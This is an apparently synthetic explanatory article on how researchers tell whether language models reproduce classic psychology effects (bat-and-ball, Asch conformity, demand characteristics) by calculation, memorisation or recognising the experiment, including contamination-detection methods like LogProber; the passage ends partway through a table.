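# Memorised results and demand characteristics when language models are given classic psychology experiments

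## Why is a human-like answer from a language model hard to interpret?

Language models are computer programs that produce text by predicting which words come next. Researchers have given them many of the experiments that psychologists designed for people. In the Stroop task, for example, people are slower to name the ink colour of a word when the word spells a different colour. An anchoring question mentions an irrelevant number before asking for an estimate, and people's estimates shift towards that number. The cognitive reflection test consists of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Each of these is a paradigm, a standard set-up that many studies reuse, and the difference in behaviour it produces in people is its effect.

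A model that shows the same effect as people may not have worked through the task as a person would. Descriptions of these experiments and their results are part of the text from which models learn, so the model may have learned the human-like answer itself, or what such an experiment ought to show. Ivanova (2023), in *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology*, addresses this problem in the first of fourteen recommendations, which is to work out what the model might have learned about a test in training before running it.

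### What a model learns from text

Developers train a language model in two stages. In the first, they split a very large collection of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. It does this by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In an example from *Language models and psychological sciences* (Sartori and Orrù, 2023), a model may give "dog" a probability of 99% after "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". When the model gives too little probability to the token that actually comes next, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that token more likely in that context.

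Nobody specifies what the parameters should store. Knowing grammar and arithmetic helps a model predict text, and so does remembering the exact wording of a sentence that appears on thousands of web pages. Models also generalise. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* (Trott, Michaelov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has seen the phrase "feed my snake" and can therefore rate "feed my iguana" as plausible too. In the second stage, developers tune the model on instructions paired with good responses, and often on people's judgements of which response is better. Chat assistants have gone through both stages.

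Researchers often work with the logarithm of a probability, called the log-probability. A token with probability 1 has a log-probability of 0. At a probability of 0.99 the natural logarithm is about −0.01, and at 0.01 it is about −4.6. A value close to zero means that the model assigned the text a high probability. The log-probability of a whole question is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

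Psychological tests are more exposed to this kind of learning than most test material. In *Assessing Contamination in Large Language Models*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) point out that these tests are generally older than machine learning benchmarks, so they have had time to spread, and that they contain fewer questions. People who build benchmarks try to keep the questions out of the training text, but psychologists had no reason to do so. The original cognitive reflection test had three questions that fit into a short paragraph, so anyone writing about it can easily quote it in full. Drossbucket's blog post *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* (2018) takes the test's first question from Daniel Kahneman's bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, and a column for general readers, *would you take the bird in the hand*, reprinted the test soon after its publication.

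### Four routes to five pence

In the British version of that first question, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat is £1.00 more expensive than the ball. People have to work out the price of the ball.

Call the price of the ball *b*, in pence. The bat then costs *b* + 100, and the two together cost 110:

*b* + (*b* + 100) = 110, so 2*b* = 10 and *b* = 5.

The ball costs 5p. Many people answer 10p, which is £1.10 minus £1.00, but a 10p ball would mean a £1.10 bat and a total of £1.20. A wrong answer that a trick question invites, like this one, is called a lure. For any total *T* and difference *D*, the correct answer is (*T* − *D*)/2 and the lure is *T* − *D*, which is twice the correct answer.

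Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, gave the three questions to 3,428 people, who on average got 1.24 of them right. He was interested in the strategy behind the scores, meaning the internal procedure by which a person (or, here, a model) gets from the question to the answer. He proposed that the lure comes to mind first and that some people then check it and some do not. The scores alone could not have supported this, so he used other evidence. The lures dominated among the wrong answers. In the margins of the answer sheets, people had often crossed out "10 cents" next to "5 cents" but never the reverse. People who fell for the lure thought the problem was easier than the solvers did, guessing that 92% of people would get it right, while the solvers guessed 62%. And people did much better on a problem about a banana and a bagel that cost 37 cents together, with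 a difference of 13 cents, where no answer comes to mind immediately and people are more likely to calculate.

Now suppose that a language model answers 5p. At least four quite different systems would do so.

- **Calculation.** The system represents the two prices and the relation between them, and solves for the ball.
- **Recall.** The system has learned this item together with its answer, and produces the answer without using the prices.
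- **Recognition of the trick.** The system has learned that puzzles of this form have a tempting remainder and that the right answer is half of it.
- **A regularity of ordinary language.** The system has learned nothing about the puzzle, but in everyday text "5p" is a likely continuation after talk of cheap items and small change.

The last of these has misled researchers before, though it may seem unlikely for a sum. Ivanova recounts the history of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test in which the system has to say what a pronoun refers to. The designers meant the test to require knowledge of the world, and by 2020 models scored above 90%. But more than a tenth of the original items could be solved by word association. In a sentence about a racecar that passed a school bus because "it" was going so fast, for example, the association between "racecar" and "fast" is enough to pick the right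 noun. Researchers later removed the first half of each sentence, which left no legitimate basis for an answer, and models still chose correctly more often than chance. Trott and colleagues raise the same worry about experiments on people. A sentence in which a steel ball hits a glass vase and the vase breaks is more plausible than one in which the ball breaks, but it is also more predictable as a string of words, so either could explain a difference in reading time.

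Changing the numbers in a problem rules out some of the four explanations. *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (2023) includes a version of the bat-and-ball problem in which a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together and the food processor costs $40 more. The correct answer for the rice cooker is $80, and the lure is $160. A model that had only memorised the original problem could not recall the answer to this one, and no common pattern in everyday language favours $80. This is a novel item, meaning that it has the same structure as the canonical (textbook) item but different content.

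The choice of numbers needs care, however. Yax and colleagues use a new item in which a scarf and a hat cost €220 together and the scarf costs €210 more. The hat costs €5, and the lure is €10. These are the same two figures as in the original, so a model that simply carried over a remembered "5" would count as having solved the new problem. (For their main purpose, which was to measure how familiar the wording of the question is to a model, the coincidence does no harm.)

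Changing the numbers in the bat-and-ball problem also doesn't show whether a model calculated the answer or recognised the trick. The correct answer is always half the tempting wrong answer, so "subtract, then halve" works for any total and difference, whether or not the model represents why. Changing the relation between the prices does distinguish the two. If the bat costs £1.00, and not £1.00 *more than the ball*, the ball costs 10p, but a model that applies the trick by habit will still answer 5p.

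The lure, "10 cents", raises the same difficulty as the correct answer, even though it is the more distinctively human response. A model may give it because it subtracts without checking, because "10 cents" appears next to this problem in almost every discussion of why people get it wrong, or because it is producing what a participant in such a study typically says. A single model's answer can also change during training. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, generated 200 variants of each puzzle from templates and tested an open model on them at successive points in its training. The model switched back and forth between the lure and the correct answer.

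### Knowing a result and acting on it

It is easy to confuse what a model has learned about an experiment with whether that knowledge affects its answers.

Contamination means that the training text contained the test items, their answers or the published results. Recall means that the model produces an answer because it learned that item and its answer, or the reported result, from text. Contamination makes recall possible but does not guarantee it, and a confident correct answer proves neither. Yax and colleagues give the example of a string in which the digits 1, 7 and 8 repeat in order. Many models will continue it correctly with near certainty, although they are very unlikely to have seen that particular question before.

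A model can also memorise a question without its answer, or the reverse. Yax and colleagues deliberately produced both cases by giving Llama 7B, a small open model, extra training on newly written puzzles. After training on the questions alone, the model predicted their wording very well but solved no more of them than before. After training on the answers alone, with the questions given only as context, it answered very accurately but predicted the wording of the questions no better than before.

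A model might also give a human-like answer because it knows the published result, even if it doesn't know the items. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) describes a simple test for this. The researchers gave a model the reference to a paper and its central claim, withheld the data, and asked it to predict the effect size. They flagged a study as potentially contaminated if the prediction was within 0.05 of the published value in Cohen's *d*, which measures the difference between groups in standard deviations. A match that close doesn't prove the model knew the result, since a well-informed guess could also produce it.

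The hardest kind of knowledge to exclude is a script, which is general knowledge of what a kind of experiment should show. A model can use a script on items it has never seen. For example, a model that has learned that estimates in anchoring experiments move towards the first number can reproduce the effect without remembering any particular study.

A model may know about an experiment without acting on that knowledge. *CogGym* (2026), a large-scale project to compare human and machine cognition, asked models to recall the title, authors and year of the source paper for 175 experiments. A correct reply would show that a model knows the study, but not that this knowledge affects its answers when it takes part in the experiment. Psychologists have discussed such effects under the name "demand characteristics" since the middle of the twentieth century.

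The standard account of demand characteristics is by the psychiatrist Martin Orne. Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, defined them as "the totality of cues which convey an experimental hypothesis to the subject". He had observed that people in experiments are remarkably cooperative. When he asked acquaintances to do five push-ups as a favour, they asked "Why?", but when he asked others to do them as part of an experiment, they asked "Where?" In another trial, each participant received some 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions to perform on each sheet, and was still working when the experimenter gave up after five and a half hours. These were informal pilot studies with three or four people to a group. Orne suggested that participants want the study to succeed, so they try to work out its purpose and behave as a "good subject" would, largely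 without being aware of it.

Several details of Orne's account carry over to language models. The procedure can be a cue, as well as the instructions. If a test is given twice with some treatment in between, any student can tell that the experimenter expects a change. Only cues that a participant perceives can have an effect, so the purpose of the same experiment may be obvious to psychology undergraduates but not to army recruits. A language model has read far more psychology than any undergraduate. Orne also thought that very obvious cues can backfire, because people who notice what the experimenter wants may lean the other way to be honest. We therefore cannot tell from the presence of a cue alone which way it influenced an answer.

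The parallel is limited because a model isn't earning course credit or hoping to advance science. The nearest counterpart to the good subject's motive is the second stage of training, in which people's approval shapes the model's responses. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), which audits 576 simulations of social behaviour, also distinguishes two sources of cues. Sometimes the researcher states the expected behaviour outright, for example by instructing simulated people to "demonstrate confirmation bias". In other studies the prompt is neutral, but the set-up is so famous that the model can infer the purpose unaided, as six recent models did in 65.2% of cases. Better wording can remove explicit instructions from a prompt, but it may not stop a model from recognising a famous experiment.

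### Inferring a strategy from behaviour

Researchers can inspect every parameter of a language model, but it is hard to work out the model's strategy from them. According to *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026), a model's internal components do not map cleanly onto psychological concepts such as working memory. Sartori and Orrù add that nobody can predict the behaviour of such large systems from their design and training text, so researchers have to explore it by experiment, much as psychologists explore the human mind. Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Psychology*, build a research programme on the same idea and expect behavioural experiments to become more useful as models become more opaque.

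Researchers have some grounds for inferring a person's strategy from their behaviour, because the participant has the same kind of brain as they do and has probably not read the paper. A language model does not have such a brain, and it may have seen the paper in training. It can give the same answer as a person but reach it in a different way, and *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* warns that a match in behaviour can therefore overstate the similarity. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) adds that models often go wrong in ways that people do not, which suggests that their successes have a different basis too.

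The problem can be put in terms of probability. Suppose that *A* and *B* are rival explanations of a model's behaviour. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a new observation on the odds between them:

odds of *A* over *B* after the observation = odds before × P(observation | *A*) / P(observation | *B*).

A model will almost certainly answer 5p to the bat-and-ball problem whether it calculates the answer or recalls it. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the answer barely changes the odds between the two explanations. Repeating the question a thousand times does not help, because both explanations predict the same answer each time. Distinguishing them requires an observation that they do not predict equally well.

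*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) proposes that a study should rule out explanations of a human-like result that come from the input, the training or the measurement. The study does not have to rule out competing accounts of the human process itself, such as whether a gambler keeps betting to recover losses or because of a mistaken estimate of value, since either way the result would reflect a human process. The paper also cautions that if a well-read observer could have predicted a model's result from the literature, that does not show that the model lacks the process, because a model that had it would give the same result.

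Solomon Asch's conformity experiment shows how different explanations can fit the same finding. Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after several confederates had all given the same wrong answer, and about a third of participants went along with the group. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) gives three possible reasons why a language model might do the same: it is generally susceptible to social pressure, it recognises the experiment and behaves as expected, or it reproduces memorised statistics. To distinguish between these, Bose ran several paradigms with and without naming the experiment in the prompt, and with both textbook and invented content. Removing the name, the vocabulary and the familiar scenario disguises the paradigm as an ordinary task, and the explanations then lead to different predictions.

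| Explanation | Novel items | Disguised tasks | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of the item or the published result | The effect shrinks or disappears, or the old answer turns up where it does not fit | The effect weakens as familiar wording and content go | Largest on canonical items, and close to the published figure |
| Following a script | The effect survives as long as the type of experiment is recognisable | The effect shrinks or disappears once the type is no longer recognisable | Depends on how clear the cues are, and may exceed the human effect |
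| A strategy shared with people | The effect survives | The effect survives, apart from changes that people show as well | Rises and falls across items and conditions as it does in people |

Two of Bose's results illustrate the table. Llama 3.3 70B, told that it was in a replication of Asch's study and given an agreeable personality, conformed in 46% of trials with the textbook lines and in 4% with invented strings of symbols, as recall predicts. The comparison is imperfect because Llama models sometimes got the symbol task wrong even without group pressure. Bose also tested framing, the tendency to choose differently when the same outcomes appear as gains or as losses. When the prompt named the paradigm, gpt-oss-120B showed an effect of 0.62 on the textbook scenario and 0.79 on an invented one. Without the name, the effect was close to zero. The effect on the invented scenario rules out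 recall of the textbook figure, but the model may still have been following a script. Bose used only one pair of scenarios, and the word "framing" in the prompt may itself have acted as an instruction.

The bottom row of the table is the most demanding because it requires human data for the new materials. Ivanova recommends collecting these data when nobody has yet tried the exact items on people. Without them, a researcher cannot say how much an effect should change when the items are disguised. Even detailed published data on people are a weaker basis for comparison. Frederick's participants found the banana-and-bagel problem easier than the bat-and-ball problem, and a model that shared the human strategy should too. But Frederick reported that difference in the 2005 article that introduced the test, so a model may have learned it from there.

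## How can a researcher tell whether a model has already seen a test?

The most direct check is to search the model's training text for the test. Trott and colleagues recommend this to psychologists who want to reuse published items, but it works only if the developer has released the text, and few have. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) released *Dolma*, an open English corpus of three trillion tokens, partly because commercial developers rarely describe their training data in detail. For most models, researchers have to rely on what the model can reproduce or on the probabilities it gives to the test's wording.

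### Searching the training text

Finding a test item in a search of the training text shows that the item was there, but failing to find it tells us much less. Li and Flanigan (2024) point out in *Task Contamination* that a plain text search can miss an example because the corpus uses a different file format or cleans up the text differently. The wording of psychological items also varies. For example, the bat-and-ball problem circulates in both pounds and dollars, so a search for "£1.10" will miss versions that use "$1.10".

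Developers therefore often look for shorter overlaps. A common rule counts a text as seen if it shares an n-gram, a run of *n* consecutive tokens, with the training text. Llama 3's developers used runs of eight tokens, and GPT-4's developers used a similar rule with 50 characters.

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) report in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* that no single length of matching text works well for deciding whether a model has seen a passage. They trained models from scratch, collected passages that the models could complete word for word, deleted those passages from the training text and trained new models on the rest. The new models still completed about 40% of the deleted passages. Some of these remained in the training text as near-duplicates or shorter fragments. Others followed a pattern, such as counting, that a model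 could continue without having seen the passage. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%. They also constructed training data that shared no n-gram (a run of n consecutive tokens) with a chosen text but still taught a model to complete it.

### Asking the model to reproduce an item

In a completion test, the researcher gives the model the beginning of a text and checks whether the model reproduces the rest word for word. Liu and colleagues prompted the model with 25 tokens and required the next 25 to match exactly. A long exact match is very unlikely by chance, so it is good evidence that the model learned the passage or something close to it. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes a more lenient version, which samples many continuations and scores their similarity to the real one.

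Short items leave little text for a model to complete. The bat-and-ball problem has only 23 words, and matching its answer exactly is not evidence that the model has seen it, because there are few ways to write "5p". Li and Flanigan accept an exact match as evidence only when a task allows many different correct replies.

A failure to reproduce an item is also hard to interpret. Li and Flanigan conclude that corpus searches and reproduction tests rarely give false alarms but miss a lot of contamination. They also compare a model's performance on tests published before and after its training text was collected. This comparison catches more contamination, but it can't help with a classic experiment older than every language model. A failure to reproduce items is more informative when there is an independent reason to think the model hasn't seen them. In *Generative AI emotion recognition from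 bodily gestures and vocal tone*, three models failed to reproduce items from two collections of acted emotions whose owners give access only to approved researchers.

*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of this kind on psychological material. It tested 21 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Qwen and GLM families on four questionnaires: the BFI-44 (personality), the PVQ-40 (values), the MFQ (moral foundations) and the SD-3 (manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy). The study used questionnaires rather than experiments, but both consist of short, fixed items that many publications reprint.

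Two of the five measures test whether the model can reproduce the questionnaire's wording. In the first, the researchers gave the model only the questionnaire's name and an item's number, and asked it to write out the item. They scored the reply by its similarity in meaning to the original, with 1 as a perfect match. In the second, they hid the item's most informative word, such as "reserved" in "I see myself as someone who is reserved", and asked the model to supply it.

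The other three measures concern the scoring. The model had to name the trait an item measures, give the number of points each answer earns, and choose the answer that would produce a given score.

| Questionnaire | Similarity of reproduced items (baseline) | Hidden words recovered | Identifying the trait, F1 score (chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFI-44 | 0.36 (0.32) | 34% | 0.96 (0.20) |
| PVQ-40 | 0.37 (0.41) | 57% | 0.91 (0.10) |
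| MFQ | 0.17 (0.30) | 35% | 0.95 (0.20) |
| SD-3 | 0.24 (0.19) | 31% | 0.93 (0.33) |

The figures are averages over all the models, and an F1 score of 1 means perfect classification. The baseline in the second column is the similarity between an item and a short definition of the trait it measures. A model that knew what the questionnaire was about, but none of its items, could score about this high. The models averaged 0.31 against a baseline of 0.32, so for most of them this measure gives no evidence that they remembered the wording.

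GPT-5 is an exception, averaging 0.56 and recovering 79% of the hidden words. On the BFI-44, its reproduced items scored 5.74 on a six-point similarity scale, where most other models scored about 2 or less. Refusals make some of the other results unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest similarity on the MFQ, 0.95, but it refused so often that this figure is based on three replies out of 96.

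Han and colleagues also count knowledge of the scoring as contamination, and nearly all the models did well on tests of it. When asked to produce a given score, they missed it by 0.45 points on average, whereas random answers would miss by 1.73 on a five-point scale and 2.17 on a six-point scale. But this doesn't show that a model had seen the questionnaire before, because the prompt supplied the item, the trait and the possible answers, and someone who had never seen the BFI-44 could work out that "reserved" has to do with extraversion. The results do show that a model could produce a desired personality profile if it inferred what the researcher wanted.

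### Reading the probabilities of the question

A researcher with access to a model's token probabilities can measure the probability the model assigned to each word of an item, even if the model would not have produced the item itself.

The probability a model assigns to an answer is a poor guide to whether it has seen the test, because a model can also be confident of an answer that it worked out or reached by following a pattern, such as the repeating digits 1, 7, 8. It is more useful to test whether the model can predict the wording of the question. Skill at arithmetic doesn't help a model predict that a puzzle will be about a bat and a ball, so a model that predicts such details has probably seen the text.

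Yax and colleagues used this idea in LogProber, a detection method for short questions. It has four steps:

1. Read the log-probability of each token in the question, given the tokens before it.
2. Add these up from the start, and divide each running total by the number of tokens in the question.
3. Fit the curve *f*(*x*) = −*A*(1 − e^(−*Bx*)) to the running totals, where *x* is the position in the question.
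4. Take the logarithms of *A* and *B*.

*A* is the depth at which the curve levels off, and *B* measures how quickly it reaches that depth. The table below shows worked examples for two invented ten-token texts. Position runs from 0 at the start of the text to 1 at the end, which is consistent with the values Yax and colleagues report.

| Position *x* | Known text: log-probability | Known text: running total ÷ 10 | New text: log-probability | New text: running total ÷ 10 |
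|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −3.0 | −0.30 | −4.0 | −0.40 |
| 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.36 | −3.5 | −0.75 |
| 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.38 | −3.0 | −1.05 |
| 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.39 | −3.0 | −1.35 |
| 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.40 | −2.5 | −1.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.0 | −0.40 | −2.5 | −1.85 |
| 0.7 | 0.0 | −0.40 | −2.0 | −2.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.0 | −0.40 | −2.0 | −2.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.0 | −0.40 | −1.5 | −2.40 |
| 1.0 | 0.0 | −0.40 | −1.0 | −2.50 |

The first token of the known text is hard to predict, but after two or three tokens the model predicts the rest, and the running total stops falling. A curve with *A* = 0.40 and *B* = 14 (log *A* = −0.92, log *B* = 2.64) fits every point to within 0.02.

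Every token in the new text is somewhat hard to predict, so the total is still falling at the end. A curve with *A* = 3.7 and *B* = 1.15 fits to within 0.03, and gives log *A* = 1.31 and log *B* = 0.14. *A* is larger than the final total of 2.50 because it is the level the curve would eventually reach if the text went on. If the total fell in a straight line, there would be no such level, and the fit would drift towards a very large *A* and a very small *B*. This is because *f*(*x*) is approximately −*ABx* when *Bx* is small, so the data would determine only the product of *A* and *B*.

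A known text therefore has a low *A* and a high *B*. Yax and colleagues found this pattern when they ran Llama 7B on seven old items from the cognitive reflection test and seven new ones with the same structure. The old items had an average log *A* of −1.04 and an average log *B* of 3.38, while the new items averaged 1.28 and 0.37. (One sentence in their article swaps "higher" and "lower", but the numbers fit the method.) The signs of contamination were strongest for Frederick's original three questions.

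A weakness of this comparison is that the old and new items also differ in wording. Some of the new items are awkwardly phrased, which would make them harder to predict in any case. The problem can be severe when seen and unseen texts come from different sources. In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026), a classifier that looked only at such texts, without using the language model, could tell the two sets apart almost perfectly. It is safer to compare the same items before and after a model learns them.

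### Learning that leaves no trace in the question

Yax and colleagues allowed that comparison by giving Llama 7B extra training. They mixed the seven new items into a standard set of 52,000 instructions, so that each item appeared 30 times during training. They also trained a second model on the instructions alone.

LogProber easily detected when the model had learned to predict both the questions and the answers, which also sharply raised its accuracy. Log *A* was −1.38, compared with 2.09 in the model that had not seen the items, and log *B* was 3.50, compared with −0.43. LogProber also detected training on the questions alone, which had not improved the model's answers, but missed training on the answers alone, which had improved them.

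This happens because training adjusts a model's parameters only to improve its predictions, and in answer-only training the model reads the question but never has to predict it. Developers commonly tune chat assistants this way. A clean LogProber result for a chat assistant is therefore some evidence about the first stage of its training but little about the second, when it could have learned the answers to a famous test. Yax and colleagues note that developers of open models often publish their tuning data, which is usually small enough to search. Researchers can't search the tuning data of a closed model.

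Shihab and colleagues found a similar gap with a different model and different material. They gave the small open model Pythia-160m extra training that included four copies of each of 200 reading-comprehension items, and compared it with a model that had the same training without them. The increase in the items' predictability, in standardised units, was 1.01 for exact copies, 0.70 for paraphrases, 0.44 for copies with the words shuffled and −0.01 for answers alone. The result for paraphrases matters for psychology because people who write articles and blogs often retell classic items in their own words.

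LogProber can also miss questions that a model has learned only lightly. Yax and colleagues trained a Qwen model on 100 copies of each of 100 multiple-choice questions, and LogProber then classified 98% of seen and unseen questions correctly. When they made the training adjustments ten times smaller, it detected only 13% of the seen questions, though it still flagged no unseen ones. They also tested CDD, a rival method that infers contamination when a model's answers hardly vary. CDD flagged every question, seen or unseen, because a confident model keeps choosing the same letter. On programming tasks, which have longer answers, CDD classified 76% correctly after the lighter training, compared with 50% for LogProber.

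### Models that hide their probabilities

Many commercial models return only text, but a researcher can estimate the probability of a word by asking for the next word many times and counting how often that word appears. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, do this for every word of a text. To limit the cost, they take only ten samples per word from commercial models. Many unlikely words would never appear in so few samples, so they give partial credit for words with a similar meaning. They also repeat the procedure with the text placed after passages the model has probably seen, and then after passages it probably hasn't, because such passages affect familiar and unfamiliar texts differently. The 23-word bat-and-ball problem would take 690 queries.

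Niu and colleagues tested the method on texts of about 32 tokens, close to the length of a psychological test item. With the threshold set to flag 5% of unseen texts by mistake, the method detected an average of 42% of seen texts across GPT-5-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude-4.5-Haiku, and 22% for Claude alone.

With an average detection rate of 42% and a false-positive rate of 5%, Bayes' rule implies that a flag multiplies the odds that the model saw the text by 8.4 (42/5), and the absence of a flag multiplies them by about 0.6 (58/95). If the initial probability were 50%, a flag would raise it to 89%, but the absence of one would lower it only to 38%. These rates were measured on Wikipedia texts and may differ for psychological items.

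Another approach is to pool the evidence from all the items in a test. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, measure how a model's confidence changes when it is shown other examples from the same dataset. Its confidence usually rises if the dataset is new to it, but can fall if it has memorised the dataset. Such methods need enough items, and psychological tests often have very few.

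Shihab and colleagues give a formula for how much contamination an audit can detect. Suppose that a detector's average scores for seen and unseen items are *e* standard deviations apart, and that the test has *m* items. To have an 80% chance of detecting contamination, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the share of items that the model has seen must be at least about

2.49 / (*e*√*m*).

With *e* = 1 and 200 items, the audit can detect contamination if the model has seen 18% of them. With seven items, the model must have seen 94%. With three items, as in the original cognitive reflection test, the formula gives 144%, so the audit would often miss contamination even if the model had seen all three. The formula is too optimistic for small audits, as Shihab and colleagues found in all nine cases they checked.

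Very familiar items are easier to detect because *e* is larger. The old and new reflection items differed by roughly three standard deviations in log *A*, so seven of each were enough to show a clear difference. A three-item test that appeared on only a few web pages would be much harder to detect.

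## Do models recognise the experiment they are in, and does it change what they do?

A model that has learned about an experiment from its training text may be able to recognise when it is taking part in that experiment, an ability called paradigm recognition. Recognising the experiment doesn't necessarily change the model's behaviour. Psychologists have had to separate recognition from its effect on behaviour in human participants, and their methods are a good place to start.

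### Participants who guess the hypothesis

Orne (1959), in *The nature of hypnosis*, examined a published study of perception. Three psychologists had hypnotised people, told them at one point that they were poor and at another that they were rich, and asked them to judge the sizes of coins. People judged the coins to be larger when told they were poor, and the psychologists concluded that people's wants and values affect what they see. They relied on hypnotic amnesia to stop participants from comparing the two states.

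Orne repeated the procedure with seven hypnotised students and eleven whom a colleague had asked to fake hypnosis. He ran the sessions without knowing who was faking. Afterwards he pressed each student to say what they thought he hoped to find. Two judges who had not seen the coin estimates rated the transcripts.

Twelve students gave significantly larger estimates when "poor", and both judges rated all twelve as having understood the hypothesis. Five showed no significant difference, and at least one judge rated four of these as having missed the hypothesis. The fifth apparently understood it but still did not show the effect. The effect therefore appeared only in students who could state the hypothesis.

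The interviews alone can't establish that the guess caused the behaviour, because some students may have worked out the hypothesis only while answering questions about it. The students who were faking provide better evidence. They had no amnesia and did not feel rich or poor, but their estimates followed the same pattern, so the cues in the procedure were enough to produce it. This still doesn't prove that the hypnotised students were responding to the cues, because, as Orne pointed out, behaviour that one person can fake may be genuine in another. Likewise, a language model's ability to act out an effect on request doesn't prove that it is acting when it shows the effect in an experiment.

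Another of his experiments shows that people under hypnosis can act out a false belief about it that they learned beforehand. Two classes heard essentially the same lecture on hypnosis, but in one, the volunteers who demonstrated it went rigid only in their dominant hand, which does not happen spontaneously under hypnosis. When students from both classes were later hypnotised, five of the nine who had seen this demonstration did the same, and none of the other nine did. The hypnotist did not know which lecture each student had attended.

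Orne (1962) concluded in *Implications for psychotherapy derived from current research on the nature of hypnosis* that there were no uncontaminated data on hypnosis, because almost everyone had some idea of how a hypnotised person behaves. He saw little prospect of getting any except from other cultures or from history. *The PIMMUR Principles* similarly proposes testing language models trained only on historical text, such as Talkie-13B. These models should know nothing about psychology experiments devised later.

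### Putting bounds on demand

Asking participants what they have guessed about the experiment is unreliable. Orne observed that they tend to say "I don't know" because they know that guessing too much would disqualify them, and that experimenters don't press them because they don't want to throw away data. He called this a "pact of ignorance".

De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, avoid the problem by adding demand on purpose. They tell some participants that they are expected to do more of something than they normally would, and others that they are expected to do less. If these statements are stronger cues than anything in the original experiment, the average behaviour of people with no wish to please the researcher lies between the averages of the two groups.

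In the dictator game, for example, a participant decides what share of a sum of money to give to someone else. Participants gave 38.2% on average when the researchers said they expected more, and 31.8% when they said they expected less. These two averages are the bounds on demand-free giving. A group told neither gave 31.3%, slightly below the range, but the difference is well within chance. In a stronger version, the researchers said that giving more, or less, would do them a favour, and the range widened to 25.1%–43.4%.

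Most psychological effects are differences between two conditions, and the method can bound these too. In another task, people alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes, either for no extra pay or for one cent per 100 points. The table shows their average effort, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the stronger version of the request.

| Condition | Researchers ask for less | No request | Researchers ask for more |
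|---|---|---|---|
| No extra pay | 0.255 | 0.341 | 0.405 |
| One cent per 100 points | 0.449 | 0.476 | 0.492 |

The ordinary estimate of the effect of pay is 0.476 − 0.341 = 0.135. Under the assumptions, the true effect could be as small as 0.449 − 0.405 = 0.044, if demand lowered effort without pay and raised it with pay. If demand worked the other way round, the effect could be as large as 0.492 − 0.255 = 0.237. Both bounds are above zero, so demand alone cannot explain why people worked harder for money.

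Across eleven standard tasks, the gap between the "more" and "less" groups averaged 0.13 standard deviations with the statement of expectation and about 0.6 with the request for a favour. De Quidt and colleagues conclude that demand effects in typical experiments are probably modest. To check whether people resist such requests, they had the same people play before and after a request for a favour. About 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% did not change and 5% moved in the opposite direction.

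Researchers could use the same method on a language model, but its assumptions would be less secure. The added statement has to be a stronger cue than the experiment itself, and a model that recognises a famous game may already predict the expected result with confidence. Developers also train chat models to follow instructions, so a model could treat "we expect you to give less" almost as an order. The bounds would then be valid but too wide to be useful.

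### How often models recognise an experiment

The September 2026 revision of *The PIMMUR Principles* measured recognition directly. The researchers gave six recent models the original instructions for the 576 simulations, which came from 350 papers, and asked what each study was simulating and what result it was expected to show. Three language models marked the answers, counting an answer as correct only if it named the phenomenon and described how it works.

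The overall recognition rate of 65.2% hides large differences between types of study. The rates below are averages over the six models.

| Type of study | Number of studies | Goal recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining games (ultimatum and dictator) | 16 | 95.2% |
| Public goods and shared resources | 28 | 91.2% |
| Conformity and peer influence | 34 | 83.9% |
| Opinion dynamics and attitude change | 57 | 65.6% |
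| Cognitive bias in social settings | 18 | 42.9% |
| Crowd movement | 10 | 8.3% |

Models recognised the classic games of behavioural economics almost every time. The rules of these games hardly vary between papers, so a new study looks much like the published ones. Recognition is also at issue in a dispute over "naming games", in which players have to settle on a shared word. Recognition rates differed less between models than between experiments, ranging from 60.4% for Claude-Sonnet-5 to 72.0% for Gemini-3.7-Flash.

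In an earlier pilot with older models, including GPT-4o, the rate was 50.8%. *The PIMMUR Principles* attributes the increase to the newer models' greater capability. That is plausible, but the pilot covered only 39 papers, so some of the increase may come from the different set of studies.

Some of this recognition may also require no knowledge of psychology, because many prompts give away the expected behaviour. The six models classified 50.6% of the prompts as steering the simulated people towards that behaviour, but this figure is rough. On a sample of 33 simulations, the models' classifications agreed only moderately with a human's (an average Cohen's kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), partly because the models flagged ordinary descriptions of personality.

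The audit also asked each model to identify the purpose of the study. A model that can do this when asked may not do it while playing the game. To find out whether recognition affects behaviour, researchers have to vary how recognisable an experiment is and compare how the model behaves.

### Five experiments with the cues removed

*The PIMMUR Principles* reran five published simulations after removing instructions or cues that could have produced the result.

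| Experiment | Change in the rerun | Original result | Result of the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of fake news | No instruction to show confirmation bias | 56.1% believed the news | 32.8% believed it |
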